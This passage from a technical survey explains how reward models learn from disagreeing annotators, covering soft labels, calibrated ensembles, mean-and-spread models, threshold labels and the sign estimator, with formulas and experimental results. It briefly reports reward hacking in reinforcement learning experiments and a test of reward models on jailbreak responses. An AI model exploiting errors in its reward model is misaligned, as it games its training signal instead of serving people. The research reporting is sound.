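For a pair on which 70 per cent of annotators agree, geometric averaging and the soft-label loss initially push the margin up with equal strength. The soft-label loss stops pushing when the margin reaches 0.85 and pulls it back if it goes higher. Geometric averaging keeps pushing it up, so the soft label affects how fast the margin grows but does not set a finite value at which it settles. Under plain gradient descent on two isolated pairs, the margin of the 70 per cent pair would even overtake that of a unanimous pair once both reached about 3. Margins trained with geometric averaging are therefore not estimates of agreement.

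Furuta and colleagues chose this design because estimating agreement accurately led to worse text in their experiments. On a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, an AI judge preferred the trained model's plans to GPT-4's in 72 per cent of cases with geometric averaging, 66 per cent with hard labels and 36 per cent with the ordinary soft-label loss. Yet the soft-label model was the most accurate at predicting which of two plans the judge preferred, averaged over several sources of plans. The researchers think the soft-label loss reproduces the preference data faithfully, but the language model then writes its single most likely answer, which can be mediocre if mediocre answers were common in training. The gap was much smaller on conversations about helpfulness, where the win rates against answers from Google's PaLM 2-L were 89, 86 and 83 per cent, in the same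 order.

The soft labels for these pairs came from a language model, PaLM 2-L, rather than from votes by a group of people. Furuta and colleagues prompted it to choose the better response and compared the probabilities it gave to the two replies, averaging over both orders of presentation. A soft label of 70 per cent is thus one model's confidence. It may resemble the share of people who would agree, but the experiments did not check this. PaLM 2-L was also used to evaluate the final outputs, which favours methods that learn its preferences well. The results are a warning that predicting preferences well does not guarantee good text, but they are weaker evidence about labels from real disagreement.

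### An earlier substitute for votes

Many older datasets have only one label per pair. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried to work out which of those labels to trust by training ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. They averaged the ten margins for each pair and called the result preference strength. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, meaning the models on average favoured the response the annotator had rejected.

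Wang and colleagues compared the original labels with GPT-4's choices on a separate set of pairs. The labels matched GPT-4's choices for 96 per cent of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54 per cent of pairs with margins near zero and 16 per cent of the 500 with the lowest. They then flipped or softened the doubtful labels, and trained the reward model to give wider margins to pairs with higher estimated preference strength. GPT-4 judged language models trained with the new reward models to be clearly less harmful, with a smaller improvement in helpfulness.

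The method works well when many labels are mistakes, but badly when annotators really disagree. All ten models learned from the same pooled labels, so they tend to share the majority's view, and they differ because of the order of training rather than because people differ. The method can't distinguish an annotator who sincerely preferred the less popular response from one who clicked the wrong button, and flipping the label removes the dissent. Datasets with several annotators per pair have since made it possible to measure disagreement directly.

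### Ensembles that divide as annotators do

A single reward model has to express a divided vote through the size of a margin. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, express it through several reward functions that disagree with one another. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's predicted agreement rate for A over B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

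p̂(A, B) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between p̂ and the true agreement rate averages at most ε. The average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses that a base language model writes. Ten equally weighted functions would match the sensitive request if seven preferred the answer and three the refusal, and the typo pair if all ten preferred the clean copy.

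Only the order of scores within each function counts, so the margins no longer have to represent agreement. This also removes the problem of cycles. In the example with three equal groups, a single set of scores could only produce a three-way tie, but three reward functions, one for each group's ranking, reproduce the two-thirds majorities exactly.

A fairly small ensemble is enough in principle. Suppose k annotators are drawn at random and each one's own reward function gets a weight of 1/k. For any pair, the predicted rate is then the vote share in a sample of k people, with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). At least one such ensemble must have an error no higher than this average. Twenty-five functions therefore suffice for ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, however large the population. Developers cannot use this proof to find the functions, because they never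 observe annotators' full reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with all agreement rates known. No efficient general method therefore exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false.

Some functions in the ensemble might represent extreme views. Another theorem limits the total weight of functions that disagree with the population far more than the best available function does. It also shows that developers can remove these functions with a bounded loss of calibration. The limit on their weight is loose at realistic error levels. For ε = 0.01, one version allows up to half the weight to belong to functions that disagree with a random annotator more than 40 per cent of the time.

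In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model so that σ(Δ) is close to the observed vote share.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's prediction from the vote share.
3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors and add it to the ensemble.
4. Adjust all the weights to minimise the squared error, then return to step 2.

On a pair where 70 per cent of the votes go to A, the initial model favours A, so the ensemble predicts 100 per cent and the remaining error is −0.3. That error pushes the next model towards B. If the next model favours B, weights of 0.7 on the first model and 0.3 on the second match the vote. But the same weights apply to every pair, so most pairs get only an approximate match.

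The experiments used ensembles of eight models, each starting from Llama 3 8B, trained on four datasets. People supplied the votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries. In PersonalLLM, by far the largest dataset, ten other reward models supplied them. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model that always picks a winner, and the gains tapered off after about six models.

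That comparison is a weak test of the ensemble. A model that can only output "A" or "B" has a squared error of at least 0.09 on a pair with a 70 per cent vote share. A single reward model trained on soft labels can give a margin of 0.85, which corresponds to 70 per cent, and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one soft-label model. The ensemble's advantage is that developers can train a separate language model on each reward function, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

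It is uncertain how different those answers would be. The functions ranked responses differently, with the least variety on the Reddit summaries. In an example about whether the Bible is based on facts, the responses that the first five functions ranked highest were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in tone and detail. The functions also may not correspond to real groups. If 30 per cent of annotators dissent on each of two questions, the dissenters may be the same people or different ones, and the vote shares don't show which.

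### Checking predictions against new votes

A strong argument for agreement as a target is that developers can test it. They can hide some annotators' votes during training and see how well the model predicts them. The expected squared error against the average of n new votes is

(p̂ − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The second term is sampling noise, which remains even when the prediction is perfect. For a 70 per cent agreement rate, it is 0.21 with one new vote and about 0.05 with four. It is the same for every model tested on the same votes, so the model with the lower expected score is closer to the true agreement rates. One new vote per pair is enough to compare models if there are many pairs. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues more generally that because a classifier's output is already a probability distribution, its training target should be one too.

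Accuracy ignores the size of the margins, so it can't test whether a model matches vote shares. Checking only that 70 per cent of votes go to A when the model predicts 70 per cent is also too lenient. If 90 per cent of votes went to A on half the pairs and 50 per cent on the other half, a model that predicted 70 per cent for every pair would pass. Squared error penalises that model because its predictions are 20 points off on every pair.

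Testing a model on new votes can show only that it predicts the people who cast them, and those people may differ from the system's eventual users. Matching how the voters split may also be the wrong aim. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split.

These tests don't measure whether a model captures how strongly people hold their preferences. Even if the three people who wanted a refusal felt so strongly that refusing had the higher average utility, the soft label would still be 70 per cent in favour of answering, a calibrated ensemble would still give the refusal 30 per cent of its weight, and both would pass the same test on new votes.

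## Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

A distributional reward model represents annotator disagreement in a single reward function by predicting a range of scores for each response, whereas a calibrated ensemble spreads that disagreement across several reward functions. Part of the case for distributional models is evidence that ordinary reward models barely capture disagreement.

### Divided pairs and ordinary reward models

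Zhang and colleagues say preferences diverge when annotators chose different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. Preferences diverge on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. In the most extreme cases, 11 and 15 per cent of pairs respectively, there were significant preferences on both sides. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one.

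The researchers also read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed, sometimes identifying several causes for one pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38 per cent in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Format played a part in 20 per cent of cases in MultiPref and 32 per cent in HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of each sample. A fifth of the MultiPref cases involved two different ways of refusing. Errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to only 14 per cent of cases in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

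Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. Their evidence is indirect. A careful reader can often find a good reason for either choice, but that doesn't show that each annotator would make the same choice again.

To see how reward models score such pairs, the researchers trained several from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One kind was trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, and its average margin was 1.57 rating points on pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice and 0.86 where most annotators saw a tie. The average was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences on both sides. The most divisive pairs therefore had margins closer to those for consensus than to those for ties.

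That model was trained on aggregated ratings, which hide disagreement. Bradley–Terry models trained on every individual vote should do better, because their margins should approach the logit of the agreement rate. The next table shows the average probability that each Bradley–Terry model gave the response it ranked higher, with the equivalent margin in brackets.

| Training data | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
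|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 79% (1.32) | 66% (0.66) |
| MultiPref, all votes | 67% (0.71) | 58% (0.32) |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 75% (1.10) | 67% (0.71) |
| HelpSteer2, all votes | 72% (0.94) | 63% (0.53) |

Training on all votes reduced the margins even where annotators agreed. Nobody opposed the majority on the agreed MultiPref pairs, which would justify a very large margin, but the equivalent margin fell to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues report that diverging pairs still got margins similar to those of agreed pairs.

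The most likely explanation is that the logit result describes the best fit to known votes, but these pairs were new, so the reward model had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree. If it can't recognise divisive pairs, the best it can do is average, as Dong and colleagues describe, and give divisive and uncontroversial pairs similar margins. Learning to recognise divisive pairs is hard with about 10,000 pairs and a few votes on each, and the causes of disagreement probably make it harder. Two answers of very different lengths are easy to tell apart, so a model that has learned that most people slightly favour longer answers will tend to give the long one a clear lead. To shrink that lead, it would have to learn on which prompts people disagree about length.

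The researchers also tested whether small margins could identify divisive pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen non-divisive one. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on all votes scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, and two large public reward models scored 0.400 and 0.494 on MultiPref.

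Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would be poor at identifying pairs on which annotators have strong opposing preferences, because it gives an even split the same zero margin as a pair that everyone rates a tie. The results are therefore poor partly because the models failed to learn agreement rates, and partly because one number per response can't represent this kind of disagreement.

### A mean and a spread for each response

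The most common distributional reward model predicts two numbers for each response, a mean score μ and a spread σ, which is the standard deviation of a normal distribution. As in Thurstone's model, someone draws a score for each response and picks the higher one. If the draws are independent,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A ratio of 0 gives 50 per cent, 0.52 gives 70 per cent and 2.33 gives 99 per cent.

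A reward model that predicts a spread of opinion could in principle represent both average intensity, as the difference between two responses' mean rewards, and annotator agreement, as the ratio of that difference to their combined spread. In the invented scoring, the average utilities differed by 1 for the typo and 2 for the sensitive request. A model could match these differences while predicting a combined spread of 0.4 for the typo, which implies 99 per cent agreement, and 3.8 for the sensitive request, which implies 70 per cent.

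Siththaranjan and colleagues train this model on ordinary choices by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability above. They also propose a categorical version that spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps, which a normal distribution cannot. In both versions, the spread is meant to capture hidden context, the researchers' term for everything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input. The spread is not meant to include uncertainty from limited data, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

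The first test used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. Both versions correctly predicted a wide range of scores for options above 0.8.

Their larger experiment used HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. At first, the models could infer the instruction from the prompt, because the harmlessness data consisted mostly of prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the pairs according to the opposite instruction. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses' means, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-spread model,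 this share was 89 per cent with the helpfulness labels, 77 per cent with the harmlessness labels and 53 per cent with the two combined. For the categorical model, the shares were 63, 53 and 41 per cent.

Both versions therefore detected that the combined data mixed two criteria. But their figures for the same data were very different, so the share is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure of disagreement. The hidden variable was also a labelling instruction, which probably had a much cleaner effect than ordinary differences in taste.

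The spread helped to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give harmful answers. The researchers took 187 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response to such a prompt, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25 per cent of the time. The distributional models did worse when the researchers compared means, at 31 per cent for the mean-and-spread version and 32 per cent for the categorical one. When they scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises a wide spread, these rates fell to 20 and 13 per cent. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 2 points for the mean-and-spread version and did not change for the categorical one.

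Zhang and colleagues changed this model to allow the two scores to be correlated, since people are likely to judge similar responses similarly, and to use the annotators' grades. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one, with the same cut-offs in the other direction. The model learns to predict how annotators' votes divide among these grades.

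Grades can distinguish pairs that look identical in simple choices. Suppose one pair has a mean difference of 2 and a combined spread of 3.8, and a second has a mean difference of 0.2 and a combined spread of 0.38. In both pairs, 70 per cent of people would choose the leading response. With the cut-offs above, 55 per cent would significantly prefer the leading response in the first pair, and 18 per cent would significantly prefer the other. In the second pair, 75 per cent would report a tie and almost nobody would report a significant preference.

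HelpSteer2's ratings made a simpler model possible. It predicts the probability that an annotator will give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and it measures divisiveness by multiplying the probabilities of a 1 and a 5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
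| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-point ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The models that use grades or ratings detect divisive pairs better than chance, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a model with an AUROC of 0.648 scores a divisive pair as more divisive than a non-divisive pair only about 65% of the time, too rarely to identify individual divisive pairs reliably.

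The choices-only model is Zhang and colleagues' version of the method from Siththaranjan and colleagues. It is a weak baseline because its accuracy on MultiPref is little better than guessing. In the original experiments, the mean-and-spread model was as accurate as an ordinary reward model on helpfulness. The gap may come from the different datasets or from poor training. The comparison also changes the labels, the loss and the treatment of correlation at once, so we can't tell which change helped.

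Zhang and colleagues used the five-point model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for divisive prompts. They read the 50 it rated most divisive. For 42 per cent of them, some language models had complied and others had refused, and another 16 per cent were ambiguous. People would plausibly disagree about such prompts, but nobody collected votes on them to check.

Other researchers predict distributions mainly to improve accuracy. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), have a language model assign probabilities to the scores 1 to 9, using the probabilities it already gives to those digits as the next word. They train it so that the chosen response is likely to score higher than the rejected one. They can also label responses "good", "normal" or "bad" to shift probability towards the top, middle or bottom three scores.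 With the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing their loss with the Bradley–Terry loss reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a wide distribution can reflect either the model's uncertainty or disagreement among annotators. Each pair in their training data has a single labelled winner, so the model has no split votes to learn the difference from. The loss also falls as a chosen response's probability moves towards 9 and a rejected one's towards 1, however people's opinions are distributed. The quality labels improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. That test used labels of overall quality, so it supports the model's confidence in its quality judgements but not its estimates of disagreement.

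### Two thresholds to fix the scale

Fang and colleagues explain why models trained only on choices can't determine the mean and spread. Multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number leaves the ratio in the formula unchanged, and therefore every choice probability too. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by assuming a fixed amount of randomness, which sets the unit of the scores.

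A single unknown multiplier on all the means and spreads would be fairly harmless, because it would preserve their relative sizes. But annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ between prompts without changing any choice probability. The typo pair could have large means and spreads and the sensitive request small ones, or the reverse. A neural network will learn particular values because it shares its weights across prompts, but the choices don't determine them. With only two responses per prompt, the data provide one agreement rate from which to estimate two means and two spreads.

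Fang and colleagues' solution is to add judgements of individual responses. Suppose there are two quality thresholds, a low one τ₁ and a high one τ₂, and that q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response's score exceeds each. Under the normal distribution,

q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / σ).

Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to those probabilities, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the mean:

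σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and then μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

For example, the thresholds might be 0 and 2. If 84 per cent of people rate a response above the lower threshold and 16 per cent rate it above the higher one, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If those shares are 60 and 40 per cent, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 3.9. The distance between the thresholds sets the unit, much as the cut-offs between grades do in the model of Zhang and colleagues.

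Fang and colleagues train on vote shares and threshold labels together, with a weight of 0.1 on the threshold part of the loss. They prove that the errors in the estimated mean and spread shrink as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets. In simulations with known means and spreads, their model recovered both. It also outperformed an ordinary mean-and-spread model when they corrupted up to 40 per cent of the threshold labels.

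Real preference datasets rarely include threshold labels, so the researchers generated them. They scored every response with Skywork, a public reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek language models used as a judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. They compared models trained on several datasets, using two benchmarks where each pair has a known preferred response. The following results are for an eight-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref. A model that always predicts 50 per cent has a log penalty of 0.693.

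| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench log penalty | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.584 | 60.4% | 0.663 |
| Bradley–Terry, hard labels | 69.0% | 0.899 | 59.9% | 0.911 |
| Mean and spread | 78.3% | 0.525 | 60.9% | 0.660 |
| Thresholds from Skywork | 82.9% | 0.459 | 61.3% | 0.652 |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek Pro | 80.7% | 0.496 | 60.5% | 0.658 |
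| Thresholds from DeepSeek Flash | 83.1% | 0.483 | 61.0% | 0.654 |

The threshold labels clearly helped on RewardBench but made little difference on PPE-P. The benefit also depended on the training data. With HelpSteer2, the models with thresholds scored 87.6 to 88.8 per cent on RewardBench, close to the ordinary mean-and-spread model's 88.2 per cent. A one-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref gained the most, rising from 48.1 per cent to 67.0 per cent with Skywork's labels.

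Some of this improvement probably comes from the quality of the scorers. Skywork is 93.1 per cent accurate on RewardBench, so its labels give a weaker model useful information about which responses are good. Fang and colleagues did not train a Bradley–Terry model with the same labels, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of fixing the scale.

They also tested whether the reward models could select better responses and help train models to produce them. For best-of-N sampling, they used up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored the selected responses with a larger reward model called UltraRM. The models with thresholds selected the highest-scoring responses, and Skywork's version did best. The other three reward models performed about equally. Selecting responses by a lower point of the predicted distribution instead of the mean improved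 the scores further.

In reinforcement learning, the models with thresholds gave stable gains throughout training. The hard-label model and the ordinary mean-and-spread model soon began to produce worse responses. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, where a language model learns to exploit errors in its reward model. They don't report the same rapid decline for the soft-label Bradley–Terry model, even though it predicts no spread. Predicting a spread is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid the problem. UltraRM gives each response a single score, so these experiments measure quality according to one reward model, not how well the responses serve people who disagree.

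### Whose disagreement the spread measures

Fang and colleagues argue that their threshold labels separate quality from preference uncertainty. They point out that the predicted means and spreads are strongly correlated in the ordinary mean-and-spread model and less so in theirs. A weaker correlation is not evidence that the spreads are right, because random spreads would also be uncorrelated with the means.

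The algebra needs the share of people who would put a response above each threshold, but an AI scorer gives each response one fixed label, such as "above both thresholds", however divided people are about it. Skywork gives a response the same score every time, and the researchers used a setting that makes the DeepSeek judges as repeatable as possible. If the reward model learned to predict these labels perfectly, the probabilities q₁ and q₂ would all be 0 or 100 per cent. If it predicts them imperfectly, the uncertainty it learns reflects how hard the scorer's labels are to predict. In the simulations, however, the threshold labels came from the same distribution as the preferences, so they contained exactly the information the method assumes.

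Human disagreement still enters through the vote shares, but these fix only the ratio of the mean difference to the combined spread. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer one response, the mean difference must be about 0.52 times the combined spread. If the AI scorer's labels lead the model to place the means 2 apart, the combined spread must be 3.8. If they lead it to place the means 0.2 apart, the spread must be 0.38. The votes are the same in both cases, so the size of the spread depends on how far apart in quality the AI scorer rates the responses. That rated difference could match the intensity of human preference if the scorer's scale matched people's, but the experiments do not test this.

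AI judges may not recognise divisive responses. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge compare pairs of MultiPref responses, allowing ties. It picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1 per cent of pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed about whether the language model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured compliance 68 per cent of the time and refusal 18 per cent. Threshold labels from a judge like this could be biased towards one side on the questions that divide people most.

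Fang and colleagues discarded every pair whose votes split evenly, so their training data also lacks the clearest cases of division. With four annotators, this removes all two-to-two votes. Their benchmarks don't capture division either. Each pair has one preferred response, so predicting those preferences well doesn't show that a wide spread corresponds to divided human votes. Zhang and colleagues' detection test checks this more directly, and Fang and colleagues report no comparable test.

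Using human threshold labels would remove the dependence on an AI scorer. Several people could judge whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent, and q₁ and q₂ would be the shares who answer yes to each question. HelpSteer2's ratings already contain similar information, since developers could count how many annotators rated a response at least 3 or at least 5.

Even then, the spread of opinion about each response would not always explain the choice between them. In the typo pair, people might differ greatly in how much they like the recipe but all agree that the clean copy is slightly better. Suppose the scores for each copy have a spread of 2 and their means differ by 1. A model that treats the two scores as independent calculates a combined spread of 2.8 and predicts that only 64 per cent of people prefer the clean copy, when everyone does. The two scores are almost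 perfectly correlated, because someone who likes one copy will like the other.

Zhang and colleagues' correlation term only partly addresses this problem. They estimate the correlation from the share of annotators who call the pair a tie. Everyone in the typo example has a slight preference, so that share is zero and the model treats the scores as independent. Absolute ratings can also widen the spread of each response's scores without any disagreement about which response is better, because a strict annotator may give both copies 3 while a generous one gives both 5.

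The spread also combines differences between people with choice noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this deliberately, since their definition of hidden context covers both an annotator's identity and random errors of judgement. In a simple model, the score someone gives on a particular occasion is the overall mean, plus that person's usual deviation from it, plus a temporary error. The total variance is then

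σ² = variance between people + variance within a person.

Threshold labels can determine the total spread, but not how much of it comes from disagreement between annotators and how much from each annotator's own inconsistency. Developers might offer several answers where people really disagree, but repeat the question or clarify the instructions where annotators are inconsistent.

Repeated ratings could separate choice noise from differences between people. Suppose the same person rates a response twice, their view doesn't change, and the noise in the two ratings is independent. The average squared difference between the ratings is then twice the within-person variance. If the total variance were 4 and the average squared difference were 2, choice noise would account for 1 of the 4 and differences between people for the other 3. MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled about 225 pairs each and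 HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators about 75 each, so sending a small fraction of those pairs back to the same people would be enough for a first estimate.

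## What choices alone can reveal about average intensity

Suppose developers want a reward margin to show how much better response A is than response B for people on average. Their target is the mean of everyone's preference intensities, which equals the difference in average utility between the two responses. Let d again be one person's intensity for A over B. For simplicity, assume that everyone is equally consistent and that d is on the scale of reward margins, so a person with intensity d chooses A with probability σ(d). Developers can estimate the mean of σ(d) from pooled choices, but their target is the mean of d.

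If σ were a straight line, the mean probability of choosing A would determine the mean of d. σ is nearly straight for weak preferences, where raising d from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of choosing A. It flattens for strong preferences, where raising d from 4 to 5 adds only about 1 point, because someone who already picks A almost every time has little room to pick it more often.

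Whether developers should aim for average utility is partly an ethical question, but average utility is also worth studying for a mathematical reason. Choices determine each person's scores only up to an added constant. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under weak conditions, the only way to rank responses that doesn't depend on those constants is by a weighted sum of people's scores, which is the average when the weights are equal. This rules out, for example, choosing the response that is best for the least satisfied person.

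### A weak majority and a strong minority

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A with an intensity of 1, and the other 30 per cent prefer B with an intensity of 4. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses two groups like these to show that standard training can favour the wrong response.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 70% | 30% | 100% |
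| Intensity for A over B | +1 | −4 | −0.5 on average |
| Probability of choosing A | 73.1% | 1.8% | 51.7% |

B's average utility is 0.5 higher than A's, but A wins 51.7 per cent of the comparisons, so the best-fitting margin is +0.07 in favour of A. If the minority cared a hundred times as much, B's lead in average utility would grow to 119.3, but the margin would fall only to +0.05.

No other analysis of these choices would solve the problem. In a second population, where everyone prefers A with an intensity of 0.07, A would also win 51.7 per cent of the time, but there A has the higher average utility. If each person compares the pair once and nobody records who they are, the two populations produce identical data. Pooled choices therefore cannot identify average intensity, or even its sign. Shirali and colleagues prove that this holds for any model in which the probability of a choice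 varies continuously with intensity, so replacing the Bradley–Terry model with a similar formula would not help.

### Firm preferences count for less

When a reward model scores many pairs, the flattening of σ affects how much weight each annotator gets. Aouad and colleagues analyse a reward model that scores a response by adding up its features, such as clarity and length, each multiplied by a coefficient for how much it matters. Each person has their own coefficients. If the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution, training learns a weighted average of everyone's coefficients, up to a constant. A person's weight is the slope of σ, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), averaged over all pairs.

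The expression p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one response over the other, measures how unpredictable a choice is. It equals 0.25 for someone with no preference, 0.20 for an intensity of 1 and 0.02 for an intensity of 4. Standard training therefore gives the most weight to the people with the weakest preferences.

Aouad and colleagues overstate their result when they add that training ignores people with extremely firm preferences. As someone's preferences grow stronger, their weight falls roughly in inverse proportion, so their influence, which is weight times strength, levels off. Training therefore comes closer to giving these people one vote each than to ignoring them. If one person's intensities have a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, someone with the same tastes but ten times the intensity has about 1.9 times as much influence, and a further tenfold increase adds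 almost nothing.

The weights can still distort what the reward model learns. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, with feature names added here, half the annotators value clarity at 2 and length at −1, and the other half value clarity at 0 and length at 1. The average values are 1 for clarity and 0 for length. The first group has firmer preferences overall, so it gets a lower weight, about 0.14 compared with 0.21 for the second. The trained model therefore rewards length almost a quarter as much as clarity.

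### Recovering the order but not the size

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy, the sign estimator, that changes only the training loss. It replaces the usual loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to each choice, with a count of the choices that contradict the model's ranking. The best ranking is then the one that agrees with the majority on as many comparisons as possible.

This works in the example with clarity and length. The two groups are equal in size, so a majority of choices favour A exactly when the groups' intensities for A add up to more than zero. Their preferences about length cancel out in that sum, so the majority always favours the clearer response. A model that ranks by clarity alone therefore agrees with every majority.

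The general guarantee requires people's deviations from the average utility to be symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the other. The response with the higher average utility then always wins a majority of choices. Economists often assume that tastes follow a normal distribution, which satisfies this condition.

The population with a weak majority and a strong minority violates it. The average is −0.5, and 70 per cent of people deviate from it by +1.5 and 30 per cent by −3.5. The sign estimator follows the majority and ranks A first, just as standard training does, so it can't improve on standard training for an isolated pair. It has an advantage when a single scoring function has to fit many pairs, because the standard loss may then rank some pairs wrongly to predict the probabilities of others more accurately.

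Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was the language model GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to a long survey. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the model estimated the probability that this person would prefer one response over the other. The researchers fitted a set of feature values to each simulated person and treated the mean over all 200 as the true average.

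| | Standard training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between learned and true average values | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked against average utility | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with twelve times the variance between people | 18.2% | 11.2% |

An angle of 41° is still large. If pairs differed equally in every direction, an angle of that size would put 23 per cent of them in the wrong order, so much of the remaining error must be in features that seldom decide these comparisons. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted annotators into groups and fitted a reward model to each, even though that method used information about which choices came from the same person.

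The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, which suggests that the method tolerates some violations. But their "true" intensities came from a language model's probabilities, and two people's probabilities for the same pair typically differed by only about 10 percentage points. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports better predictions on real human-feedback datasets, but predicting further choices tests agreement, not average utility.

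The new loss depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged, and the method cannot determine the absolute size of the margins. If utility is a sum of fixed features, the method still recovers their relative importance, so the margins are proportional to average intensity, but in an unknown unit. A more flexible reward model recovers only the order, which is enough for best-of-N sampling but, as Aouad and colleagues acknowledge, not generally for reinforcement learning.

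The guarantee's error bound also shrinks slowly, with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual square-root rate.

### How much average utility can be lost

If choices can't identify the best response, developers might still want to know how bad the chosen one could be. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half of the average utility that was possible.

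They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone has the same consistency β, so a person chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)). With β = 4, the 70% who weakly prefer A might value A at 0.25 and B at 0, and the 30% who strongly prefer B might value A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility is then 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B, so choosing B would give about 1.7 times the average utility of choosing A.

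The ratio depends on where zero lies. If the majority valued A at 1 and B at 0.75, everyone's choice probabilities would stay the same, but the averages would be 0.7 and 0.825 and the ratio only 1.2.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β / (4σ(β) − 2).

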